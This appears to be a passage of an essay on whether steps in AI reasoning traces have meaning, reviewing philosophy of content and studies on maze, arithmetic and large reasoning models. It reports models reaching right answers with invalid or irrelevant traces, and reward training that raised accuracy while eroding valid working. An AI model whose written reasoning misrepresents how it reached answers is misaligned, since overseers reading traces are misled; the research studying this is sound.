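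One remedy, suggested by Brandom, is to subtract the conditions that a belief shares with actions that don't rest on it. That would remove the conditions about the answer key and the length limit, since either can make anything the model does fail. González de Prado Salas worries that it would also remove any part of the truth condition that the belief shares with other beliefs. In mathematics that could be a lot, because every answer depends on the laws of arithmetic.

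### A lemma that holds in every circumstance

The cupboard might have been empty, but n² − 1 has to be divisible by 8 when n is odd. Philosophers call truths that could not have been otherwise *necessary*, and truths that could have been otherwise *contingent*. Success semantics was designed for contingent beliefs, and Hugh Mellor, one of its main defenders, applied it only to those.

Rumfitt (2016), in *Tempered Pragmatism*, illustrates Mellor's version with a trip to a pub. I want a cider, I believe that the pub is open, and I walk there. The pub's being open does not on its own ensure that I get a cider, so Mellor says that it is necessary and sufficient "in its circumstances", with everything else as it needs to be. Rumfitt argues that the theory is empty if these are just the circumstances in which I get a cider exactly when the pub is open. If they are instead the ones in which my belief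 and desire are exactly what it takes to get me to the pub, the theory is false, because I may arrive without the money I believed I had, or find the pub closed and get a bottle from a friend in the car park.

The rule for steps is more definite because it requires the other steps to be true, not just written down. But it uses "true" to explain what it means for a step to be true. Solving for all the steps at once may make this circularity harmless. Rumfitt is more pessimistic about such theories and concludes that an account of content has to take some notion of truth for granted.

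Necessary truths pose a further problem even if the circle is harmless. Philosophers commonly identify a belief's truth condition with the set of possible circumstances in which it is true, and González de Prado Salas notes that the defenders of success semantics he discusses accept this. The true lemma, the factorisation n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) and the remark that 30 = 2 · 3 · 5 all hold in every circumstance, so on this view they have the same content. The false lemma and the claim that 8 does not divide 0 hold in no circumstances, so they also have the same content as each other. A theory that distinguishes only between true and false mathematics can't explain what any particular lemma is about.

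Partial results avoid this difficulty because they change with the problem. Suppose the upper limit is N instead of 30, and step 4 still reads "there are 15 odd numbers in the range". The answer drawn from it is right when N is 29 or 30 and wrong for every other limit, since 28 gives 14 and 31 gives 16. The miscount, "there are 16 odd numbers in the range", would be right for 31 and 32. Strictly, a sentence that mentions the number 30 is as necessary as the lemma. But the step gives information about the problem at hand. A competent model given an upper limit of 40 would write 20 instead of 15, so the number depends on the question, much as a belief about cookies depends on what is in the cupboard.

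So problems can play the role of possible circumstances, and the success condition of a step becomes the range of problems in which it leads to right answers. This works for partial results. But the true lemma and the false lemma both lead to the right answer for every upper limit, so we can't learn anything about the content of either by changing the limit.

### Asking about 16

The false lemma that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n leads to a wrong answer only when the divisor changes. The table shows the results for the numbers from 1 to 30. The rows for 24 and 48 also use the fact that 3 divides n² − 1 unless n is a multiple of 3.

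| Divisor asked about | Values of n that work | Answer from the true lemma | Answer from the false lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 7 | leaves it open | 15 |
| 48 | 5 | leaves it open | 10 |

With divisor 16, the false lemma gives a wrong answer for every upper limit of 3 or more. It also fails for 48, a multiple of 16. On the other rows it does as well as the true lemma.

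This makes it hard to say what the false lemma means under the rule for steps. If only questions with divisors like 4, 8 and 24 count, a right answer requires only that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. That is true, so the false lemma is true under the rule. If the question about 16 also counts, a right answer requires that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, so the lemma is false. If only the original question counts, a right answer requires even less. The answer 15 is right if any 15 of the 30 numbers work, so the lemma is no longer about odd numbers.

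Whyte would answer that all the questions count, because his principle covers any desire that the belief could combine with. But applying the principle then depends on what the agent would do in each case. Suppose two models both write the false lemma when the divisor is 8. When the divisor is 16, one of them writes it again and answers 15. The other tries n = 3, gets 8, sees that 16 doesn't divide it, and finds the seven values that work. The lemma functions as a claim of divisibility by 16 in the first model and as a clumsily written claim of divisibility by 8 in the second. The theory would therefore count the second model's lemma as true, although a teacher would mark it wrong in both.

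The same words could have different contents in two models, since people also misuse words in consistent ways. The truth of a step would then depend on facts about the model that a reader can't see on the page. Those facts may also be vague, because a model writes a somewhat different trace on every attempt. It might repeat the false lemma in six out of ten attempts at the question about 16 and check small cases in the other four. González de Prado Salas raises a related problem about people. Someone in the eleventh century could have beliefs about chairs without any disposition to do things with chairs in zero gravity, and a theory that goes beyond a person's actual dispositions needs a reason to extend them in one way rather than another. With a model, we can at least ask the extra question and see how it answers.

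Rumfitt finds it odd that Mellor's theory covers only what a belief leads to and leaves out what it rests on. Nobody can believe that it is raining while seeing clearly that it is not, so part of having a belief is being sensitive to evidence against it. Evidence against the false lemma is easy to produce, since 3² − 1 = 8. If the model works this out and then withdraws the lemma, the step was sensitive to whether 16 divides, even if the question was only about 8. If the model writes "3² − 1 = 8" and carries on as before, that is some reason to think that the 16 never played any part in its reasoning.

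Logic gives the same reading more directly. Michael Dummett, whose views Rumfitt discusses, considered the idea that the content of a complex statement consists of the consequences that the rules of logic let us draw from it. The lemma is about every odd n, so these consequences are its instances: 16 divides 0, 16 divides 8, 16 divides 24 and so on. The second is false, so the lemma is false even if the model never applies it to n = 3. That verdict seems right, but it comes from the rules for the word "every", not from how often the lemma led to right answers. Dummett found the theory incomplete, because the chain of consequences ends in simple statements whose content must come from somewhere else.

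### Suppositions

Step 3 of the sound trace begins, in effect, "suppose n is even". A supposition is neither true nor false, so the rule for steps does not apply to it. But the case produces a conditional that can be true or false, namely that if n is even then 8 does not divide n² − 1. The final answer depends on that conditional and on the corresponding one for odd n. In the question about n³ − n, the conditional for even n is that 8 does not divide n³ − n. That is false, and a model that relied on it would answer 15 instead of the correct 18.

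*Conditionals* (Mellor and Bradley, 2022) starts from the observation that people who act for a purpose believe they will achieve it if they act and fail if they don't, and that the action succeeds if and only if those beliefs are true. So success semantics can treat the conditional at the end of a case like any other step, though it still has its usual trouble with necessary truths.

A supposition still has to mean something, as this refutation of the false lemma shows: "Suppose 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. Then 16 divides 3² − 1, which is 8. It does not, so the supposition is false." The supposition has the same words as the lemma and presumably the same content. But writing it is not an error, and the refutation works only because the supposition is false. Ramsey distinguished the content of a belief from its "affirmative character", which is present when someone judges that something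 is so and absent when they merely wonder about it. A supposition has content without the affirmative character.

That is awkward for a theory that starts from action. R. B. Braithwaite defined believing something as considering it and being disposed to act as if it were true. Rumfitt objects that someone who is only pretending may act the same way. A model in the middle of a case split is in a similar position, since it writes for a line or two as if n were even. The answer's success can't directly give "n is even" its content, because the answer does not depend on n being even. The content has to come from steps where the model asserts that some number is even, and from the conditionals that begin with the supposition.

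### Keeping only the last step

Nanay applies success semantics only to the states that guide action directly, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. His example is a person throwing a ball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. At first every throw misses, but after some practice the throws go in. When the person takes the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout, so something other than belief must be guiding the arm. Nanay thinks the success of the throw can explain what that something represents.

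He also weakens the link with success. A correct pragmatic representation doesn't guarantee success, but makes it more probable whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Only the line just before the answer passes this test. If "so 15 of the numbers work" is true, then 15 is the right answer, whatever mistakes came earlier. Earlier steps fail the test because, as in the two-error trace, correcting just one error can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

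On this view the lemma, the factorisation and the case split have no content of the relevant kind. Nanay never claimed that the theory extends to them, and he left mental actions aside, so he might not accept that it applies to the last line of a trace either. Even if it does, the content of that line isn't settled. González de Prado Salas objects that many conditions raise the probability of success. A frog that snaps at a fly in front of it is more likely to succeed if the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere (assuming the frog is), but that isn't what the frog represents. Likewise, an answer of 15 is more likely to be right if the true number is odd, or if it lies between 10 and 20. Restricting the theory to the last step removes the problem of companions, but it leaves most of the trace without content of this kind and doesn't resolve this indeterminacy.

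### Lemmas as instruments

Perhaps lemmas don't need content of their own. In a 1925 lecture on the infinite, the mathematician David Hilbert separated statements that anyone can check by a finite calculation, such as 3² − 1 = 8, from what he called *ideal* statements, which make claims about infinite collections that no calculation can check. He held that ideal statements mean nothing in themselves. Mathematicians may still use them, he argued, because they simplify reasoning, as imaginary numbers simplify algebra, provided that adding them never leads to a contradiction.

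The counting lemma is not a clear example of an ideal statement. Hilbert placed general claims about every number between calculations and ideal statements, holding that they become definite only when someone supplies a number. But his attitude carries over easily to reasoning traces. The final answer and the partial results are calculations that can be right or wrong, and the lemma is a tool for getting from one to another. On this view, the useful question is whether the false lemma is a safe tool, and it's a mistake to ask whether it "really" means 8 or 16.

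The false lemma fails Hilbert's condition, which applies to everything that could follow from a statement. At n = 3 the lemma implies that 16 divides 8, which contradicts simple arithmetic. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the false lemma can be used to derive 14 or any other number as the answer. The false-lemma trace gives 15 every time only because the model does not use those derivations. The final-answer reward is a much weaker test because it depends only on what the model happened to derive on the questions it saw. The false lemma passes that test as long as no question depends on divisibility by 16.

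So on Hilbert's view, we can reject the false lemma without first giving it a truth condition. The view gives less guidance about a lemma that is consistent with everything and plays no role in reaching the answer. It also requires someone to know which derivations are legitimate. That depends on what "divides" and "every" contribute to them, which is much of what a theory of content was supposed to explain.

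### What the past successes depended on

Ruth Millikan's theory also starts from use, but from past use. As Dokic and Engel summarise it, she distinguishes the part of a system that produces a representation from the part that consumes it, and holds that the consumer fixes the content. The content depends on the conditions under which the consumer did the job it was selected for. She calls these conditions "Normal", with a capital N because they need not be common. A mechanism may fail most of the time and still have survived because of the times it worked.

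In a trace, the same model is both producer and consumer, and training selects for ways of using earlier lines that lead to right answers. On Millikan's account, the content of a lemma would depend on what explains how those uses succeeded.

Applied to one sentence at a time, this has the strange result that no lemma that ever helped could be false. Suppose that in training a model often wrote the false lemma that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and always on questions about divisibility by 8. The fact that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n explains its successes. The lemma itself can't explain them, because it is false.

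The account does better when applied to a whole family of sentences. A model writes many lines of the form "k divides this expression for every odd n" and uses them all in roughly the same way. If the best explanation of its successes with these lines is that k usually did divide the expression, then that is the Normal condition for the family. The false lemma belongs to the family, so its truth condition is that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and it is false even in a model that has never been given a question about 16. An English reader would reach the same verdict, but here it follows from the history of the model's own successes. Some of the earlier difficulties remain. For example, González de Prado Salas notes that Normal conditions also include a long list of background conditions, and that it is unclear how Millikan's theory keeps them out of the content.

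The verdict depends on the successes having been explained correctly, and they may not have been. The model may have recognised the type of problem and reached the right count without relying on the lemma. Or the line stating it may have helped for reasons other than its truth. David Papineau's example, which Dokic and Engel discuss, is the belief that one will not get hurt in a coming fight, which can help people fight well even when it is false. He calls this a secondary purpose of the belief and thinks that its content comes from its primary purpose, which is to lead to success when it is true. If a family of steps were useful only in the secondary way, this account would give them no truth conditions.

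So whether lemmas have content on Millikan's account depends partly on whether the attempts that earned rewards in training succeeded because their steps were true, which is an empirical question. Counting the true steps in successful traces would not be enough to answer it, because a true step can contribute nothing to the answer, like the remark about 30. One would also have to know whether false steps would have led to fewer right answers, which can be measured on problems where a program can check every step.

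## Mazes and school arithmetic: models whose steps can be checked by program

Testing whether false steps lead a model to fewer right answers requires knowing which steps are false. When the steps are in ordinary English, people have to check them, and they often disagree. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models on mazes, where every step is an entry in a search log that a program can check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did the same with school arithmetic. Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati worked on both studies, but the results differ: irrelevant steps helped the maze models a great deal but did not help the arithmetic models on long problems.

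### A search log for each maze

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of which are walls. The model reads a description of the grid, with a start and a goal, and has to write a path that moves from one free cell to the next. The standard algorithm for this is A\* search:

1. Put the start on a list of *open* cells, which are waiting to be explored.
2. Pick the open cell with the smallest g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. Move that cell to a list of *closed* cells.
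3. If it is the goal, follow the moves back to the start and give the path.
4. Otherwise put its free neighbours on the open list and go back to 2.

Valmeekam and colleagues had the algorithm keep a log. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" puts the cell (1, 4) on the open list, one move from the start and at least two from the goal. A "close" entry moves a cell to the closed list. The log is the reasoning trace, each entry is a step, and the path is the final answer. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on 500,000 solved mazes, so they could not have picked up any meaning from human text.

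The checker reads a model's log entry by entry and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the log if an entry makes no sense, if the model opens a wall or a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, if it closes a cell that wasn't open, or if it never closes the goal. It also rejects the log if the path the model then writes differs from the path the log leads to. A log that passes every check is a *valid trace*. The check is looser than A\* because it doesn't require the model to close open cells in A\*'s order or to find the shortest path.

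### Correct, swapped and missing logs

Valmeekam and colleagues compared three kinds of training data. One had only mazes and correct paths. Another added the correct search log for each maze. The third kept the correct paths but gave each maze the search log from a different maze.

They also varied the type of maze. Wilson mazes, generated by Wilson's algorithm, have no loops. Random-wall mazes have walls in 30% to 50% of their cells and often have loops. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes for which each model found a path. Two of the maze types were not in any model's training data.

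| Training mazes | Training logs | Wilson | Depth-first (no loops) | Drunkard's walk (caves) | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall | correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall | swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On new Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct logs wrote a valid trace for 97.7% of its right answers. The model trained on swapped logs wrote no valid traces but got slightly more answers right. It had learned to write the log of a search through some other maze, so most of its logs failed by closing a cell that wasn't open or entering a wall. On random-wall mazes, swapped logs kept their advantage when the researchers retrained the models from a different random starting point.

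The swapped logs must have helped in some way, since the model without logs reached only 10.0%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than truth in the logs. In a further test with 50,000 Wilson mazes, they varied the share of swapped logs. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the share approached 100%.

An experiment with a larger model is less favourable to this view. Valmeekam and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the logs written in English. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training without logs, 100.0% with correct logs and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. The model did worse with swapped logs than with no logs on four of the five maze types, and better with correct logs than with swapped ones on all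 five. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with their main finding, because training with swapped logs greatly improved the model. But training on the paths alone accounts for that improvement. They also suspect that Qwen3-8B's earlier training included maze problems, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The model trained on correct logs had probably not learned A\* in general. When the researchers trained such a model on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among its correct answers, the share with valid logs fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. In another test, a model trained on Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, which A\* could have solved with very little work. The model often kept writing until it reached its length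 limit.

### Rewarding the path

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further on 10,000 new mazes with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table splits each model's attempts on its own type of maze into three groups. The figures come from multiplying the study's accuracy by the share of right answers that had valid logs.

| Model with correct logs | Right path, valid log | Right path, invalid log | Wrong path |
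|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, before rewards | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Wilson, after rewards | 88.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Random-wall, before rewards | 45.6% | 10.6% | 43.8% |
| Random-wall, after rewards | 38.7% | 50.4% | 10.9% |

The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. All of its improvement came from right answers with invalid logs. The Wilson model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its share of valid logs stayed close to 98%.

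The expected reward, α + ε(1 − α), can rise through α, the probability of valid working, or through ε, the probability that invalid working ends in the right answer. α rose in the Wilson model and ε in the random-wall model. If valid logs nearly always lead to a right path, as the study's error counts suggest, the random-wall model's ε rose from about 20% to about 82%, and its α fell.

The random-wall logs also became better formatted as they became less accurate. Across all the test mazes, the share of logs that the checker could not parse fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, but the share whose first error was closing a cell that was not open rose from 18.0% to 40.2%.

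The study doesn't explain why the two models developed so differently. One possible reason is that a maze without loops has only one direct path, whereas a random-wall maze often has many, and the study counts any of them as correct. A careless search would then be less likely to produce a wrong answer in a random-wall maze. The reward also improved models with swapped logs. The Wilson version reached 99.5% on its own type of maze, but the checker still rejected every log.

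### The manatee problem

The arithmetic study used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in the style of school exercises. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

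All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference solution gives each quantity a letter:

- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16
- organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14

The *dependency graph* of the problem has a point for each quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another if the second is computed from the first. Here w has arrows to A and m, A has arrows to Q and z, Q has an arrow to m, and m has an arrow to z. The solution leaves out the walruses because they have no path to z.

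The program that writes the problem also has the graph of how its quantities depend on one another, so another program can check a model's trace against it. To pass, the trace must define every letter before using it, compute each quantity from exactly the inputs in the graph, get the arithmetic right, and end with the quantity in the question. The checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs, so one trace passed with an answer of 22 instead of 20. It had multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

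### A right value with the wrong content

Puduppully and colleagues' checker compares the quantities a step uses, not just their values. In their example, a model computes the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, where A is the number of manatees in a marsh and Q is the number of salivary glands in a manatee. A and Q are both 21, so the step still gives 16 and the final answer is still 14. The checker would reject the step anyway, because it adds manatees to ilea.

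The step would pass the rule for steps from success semantics, at least on this problem, because the answer is right. As an equation between numbers, m = A + w is even true. The mistake is in what the step is about, which doesn't affect the answer.

Changing the numbers in the problem doesn't always expose the mistake. If each manatee had 5 ilea instead of 18, A and Q would both be 8, because the problem sets the number of glands equal to the number of manatees. A and Q differ only if that part of the problem changes. If each manatee had 4 salivary glands, Q + w would be 22 and the answer would be 2, but a model that used A would still get 16 and answer 14. So success can distinguish the two contents only if we measure it on problems with a different graph.

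One could also defend the step. Someone who had noticed that Q equals A might write A + w as a shortcut, and a teacher would probably accept it. The checker is stricter, so some of the traces it rejects may contain no real error. In other cases the model got the right number by luck. In one problem, it should have found the number of thalami in each stork by adding 7 to the number of organs in each owl, but it added 7 to the number of cells in each owl. Both numbers were 0 because the owls had no organs.

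### Right answers on longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations in its solution (5 for the manatee problem). They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The training used only correct traces without unnecessary steps, and no rewards.

On problems with 15 operations, the main model answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. At 20 operations, it answered 83.3% correctly, and 7.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, those figures were 58.0% and 31.6%. Doubling the amount of training hardly changed this.

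Of the 750 invalid traces that led to right answers at 23 operations, the checker could not parse 352, in some cases because of a slip such as writing a capital U for a variable named u. Another 377 used a wrong input somewhere. In 234 of those, the wrong input or the result had the same value as the right one, and in another 119 the wrong value was later multiplied by zero. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error. Someone who read the trace without comparing it to the problem would have found no fault in about half of the 750.

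In the study, valid traces also led to the right answer much more often than invalid ones. At 23 operations, 1,626 of the 1,735 valid traces (94%) ended in the right answer, compared with 750 of the 2,361 invalid traces (32%). The 32% overstates the advantage of an invalid trace over a blind guess, because a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. A zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

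This comparison doesn't prove that the valid steps caused the right answers, because a harder problem could lead to errors in both the trace and the answer. Changing the traces a model learns from is a better test.

### Swapped, garbled and missing steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on traces from other problems, on garbled traces, and on answers alone. They garbled a trace by shuffling the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of its sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

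| Training traces | 1 to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% garbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% garbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% garbled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All garbled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Only the model with correct traces wrote valid ones. The model with swapped traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, even though its steps had nothing to do with the question. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11. But the model with no traces did just as well on such short problems and better overall, so the lines about canned food weren't helping. On long problems, both models did hardly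 better than always answering 0.

With 30% of the sentences in the traces garbled, the model still solved 74.9% of the problems with 15 operations, against 24.7% without traces. It began by writing a jumble of words, letters and numbers, then continued in proper sentences that used letters from the jumble. In one example, these sentences used B = 13 and K = 22, the correct values of two quantities that the trace had never properly defined, and the final answer was right. In another, a sentence used 5 from the jumble instead of 19, and the error carried through to the answer.

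The jumble seems to store values that later steps depend on. No reader could parse it, and the checker rejects all such traces, but some of its letters appear to stand for particular quantities in the problem. So although a valid trace is evidence that its steps have content, an invalid trace is not good evidence that they have none. This is harder to explain if steps get all their meaning from readable text than if their use in reaching the answer contributes to their meaning.

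Puduppully and colleagues also produced idle steps on purpose, by training a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question needed it. On 15-operation problems, this model computed an average of 2.5 unnecessary quantities per trace, and only 40% of its traces had none, compared with 99.9% for the main model. These correct but unnecessary steps don't seem to have made its answers less accurate. On 23-operation problems it got 68.7% right, against 58.0% for the main model, although two runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points.

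The absence of unnecessary steps, like their presence, can come from the training text. iGSM's designers had interpreted short solutions as a sign that their models planned which quantities to compute. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by changing the question in existing problems to ask about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the main model included unnecessary steps in 3.7% of its correct answers to the changed questions, compared with 0.4% for the original questions. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities had been needed to answer the original question.

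### Why the two tasks came apart

The swapped logs usually worked as well as the correct ones or better on unfamiliar mazes, but they were useless on longer arithmetic problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the test problems were unfamiliar in different ways. A new type of maze rearranges the walls in a grid of the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more calculations, each using the result of the last.

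A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, 12 in the arithmetic models. These models can probably do four operations in one pass, which would explain why a model without traces rarely failed on problems of that length. Fifteen operations in a row are too many, so the model has to write down intermediate results for the right problem and read them again. This fits an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, which Puduppully and colleagues cite. Models in that experiment wrote meaningless filler tokens before the answer. The filler worked about as well as real steps on a task whose parts could be done at the same time, but it didn't seem to replace steps that had to be done in order.

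The form of the answer may also matter, though neither study tested this. An arithmetic answer is a single number, while a path through a maze is a long series of moves, and the model can use each move to choose the next. Writing the path might therefore let the model do some of the computation that it would otherwise need an accurate log for.

The two studies also made slightly different comparisons. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on models with correct logs, and those models did badly. If tested on longer searches, models with swapped logs might have failed as completely as the models with swapped arithmetic traces did. So far, the evidence that true steps don't matter in mazes comes mostly from tests that changed the layout.

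### Whether success depended on true steps

On Ruth Millikan's account, the steps in a trace have truth conditions if their truth explains why past uses of them succeeded. The steps of the swapped maze models fail this test because none of their logs was true of the maze in question. An entry that closes a cell is still false if we give it the meaning it has in the A\* program, but whether it was true had nothing to do with the model's success.

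The random-wall model with correct logs is harder to judge, because it first learned to write true logs and rewards then changed what it wrote. By the end, more than half of its right answers on its own type of maze came with invalid logs, so further updates would mostly have reinforced steps that were not part of any valid search. Nearly every rewarded log from the Wilson model was valid. Millikan's account might therefore give a log entry a truth condition in the Wilson model, but give the same entry a less secure one, or none, in the random-wall model.

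Even when the Wilson model's log is valid, the path may not have depended on it. The version with swapped logs did better without any true steps, so the task doesn't require them. But the Wilson model may still use its steps, just as one person may need paper for sums that another can do without it. To find out whether a particular model uses its steps, a researcher has to change them and see whether its answer changes, as several groups have done with large reasoning models.

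The evidence that true steps help is strongest in arithmetic, where models needed traces that were at least partly about the right quantities to solve longer problems. On short problems the steps probably didn't help, since models without them did equally well. The same line, A = 3 + w, could then be necessary in a long solution and useless in a short one. If we apply Millikan's account to a whole family of steps, such lines could get their content from their use in long problems and have the same content in short ones. But the arithmetic models received no rewards. They were trained to predict the next token in correct traces, so this evidence shows that true steps can help a model, but not whether a final-answer reward would preserve them.

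Both groups limit their claims. The models were small and the problems artificial, and Puduppully and colleagues say their results should not be extrapolated directly to the most advanced systems. They also note that they checked only what the models wrote. A model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid, and a valid trace may not record how the model reached its answer.

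### Should anyone read traces as thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, that people should stop treating traces as a view of a model's thinking. They allow that a trace may have a meaning people can read, but argue that it doesn't need one. A trace may make sense because it resembles human working in the training text, and the model may not have done the corresponding calculation.

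Their evidence includes the mazes and question-answering experiments, in which training on false steps with right answers gave better results than training on true steps. They also report a study in which adding a trace to an answer made people more likely to accept it, even when the answer was wrong.

As an alternative, they propose to think of a trace as an addition to the question. Let T be the question and PA some added text, and call the addition useful if

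$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T).$$

This formula does not require PA to be true or even readable, and training could teach a model to write whatever additions work best. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. They exclude the commands that a model sends to outside programs, because those programs must be able to interpret them.

The formula seems right as far as it goes, but it is compatible with traces that do have content. "A = 21" is also an addition that makes the answer to the manatee problem more likely, and one obvious reason is that A is 21. Their argument about "aha" has a similar problem. They object that the word can't mark a sudden insight, because writing it only adds one token to the model's context. But writing an intermediate result also adds only a few tokens, and on long arithmetic problems the next step needs those tokens.

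Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. He says that his company's model reasons as a human would, and that some earlier critical results from Apple researchers reflected a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He was not replying to the maze study, but everyone Quanta interviewed accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Kambhampati doesn't deny that those systems solve hard problems. He suspects that they retrieve and combine patterns from their training text, and compares the trace to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

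The arithmetic study, which he helped write, is a better reply to him. It found that correct traces let models solve much longer problems than irrelevant traces did, and concluded that the meaning of the steps matters for that kind of generalisation. "Mumbling" describes the lines about canned peas quite well, but those lines didn't help. His warning about trust holds up better. On problems with 23 operations, almost a third of the right answers came with invalid traces, although the model had been trained only on valid ones.

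Neither side can test its view on the strongest models from outside, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's working.

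## Deleting and altering steps in large reasoning models

Nicholas Shea's account of representation, which ties a system's task to its history of feedback, also requires that later processing be sensitive to whatever carries content. Williams explains this with Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. The differences in hue might happen to match a pattern in the person's surroundings, such as the distances between local shops, but the hues wouldn't represent those distances, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

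Shea's condition is about states inside a system, whereas a step is a piece of text. But a reasoning model processes its own earlier text each time it writes another token, so we can ask whether its later processing is sensitive to a given step. An idle step fails the condition. The remark "30 = 2 · 3 · 5" is true, and it has its ordinary meaning if steps get their meaning from human language. But it represents nothing for the model if the model would have carried on in the same way without it.

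A system can react to things that have no bearing on its success, so sensitivity isn't enough for content. Williams also asks whether the system's success depends on how well its state matches what that state is supposed to represent. For the step "there are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30", this would mean that the model tends to answer correctly when the number in the step is right and incorrectly when it is wrong. Researchers can test for both sensitivity and this dependence by changing a step and checking the answer.

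### A score for each step

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on eleven open models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. They treated each sentence as a step, following *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences in a trace matter. To alter a step, they raised or lowered its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or deleted the step if it had no numbers.

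They then stopped the trace straight after the step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer that the model had reached with its full trace. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again with altered numbers in all the earlier steps. Let p(C, s) be the probability after earlier steps C and step s, and let a prime mark an altered version. The score of a step is

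$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(C,s)-p(C,s')\big| + \big|p(C',s)-p(C',s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound, and the second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the numbers before it are wrong.

In an example with invented figures, a model gives the answer 15 a probability of 0.98 after the step "There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30". If the step says 17 instead, the probability is 0.97, because the model can easily count again. When the earlier steps contain errors, the probability is 0.60 with the correct step and 0.10 with the altered one. The differences are 0.01 and 0.50, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.26. The model hardly needed the step when the earlier steps were correct, but the step was enough to lead it to the right answer when they were misleading.

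Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, but 2.3% of the steps mattered far more, scoring above 0.7. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, although the sorting rule counted almost any line with digits or an operator as a calculation.

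Some of the decorative steps were checks. One model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion. A check that confirms a correct answer should not change it, so it's fairer to test checks that follow an error. Zhao and colleagues also altered the steps before a check, and found cases in which the model followed the altered steps to a wrong answer even though the check itself was correct.

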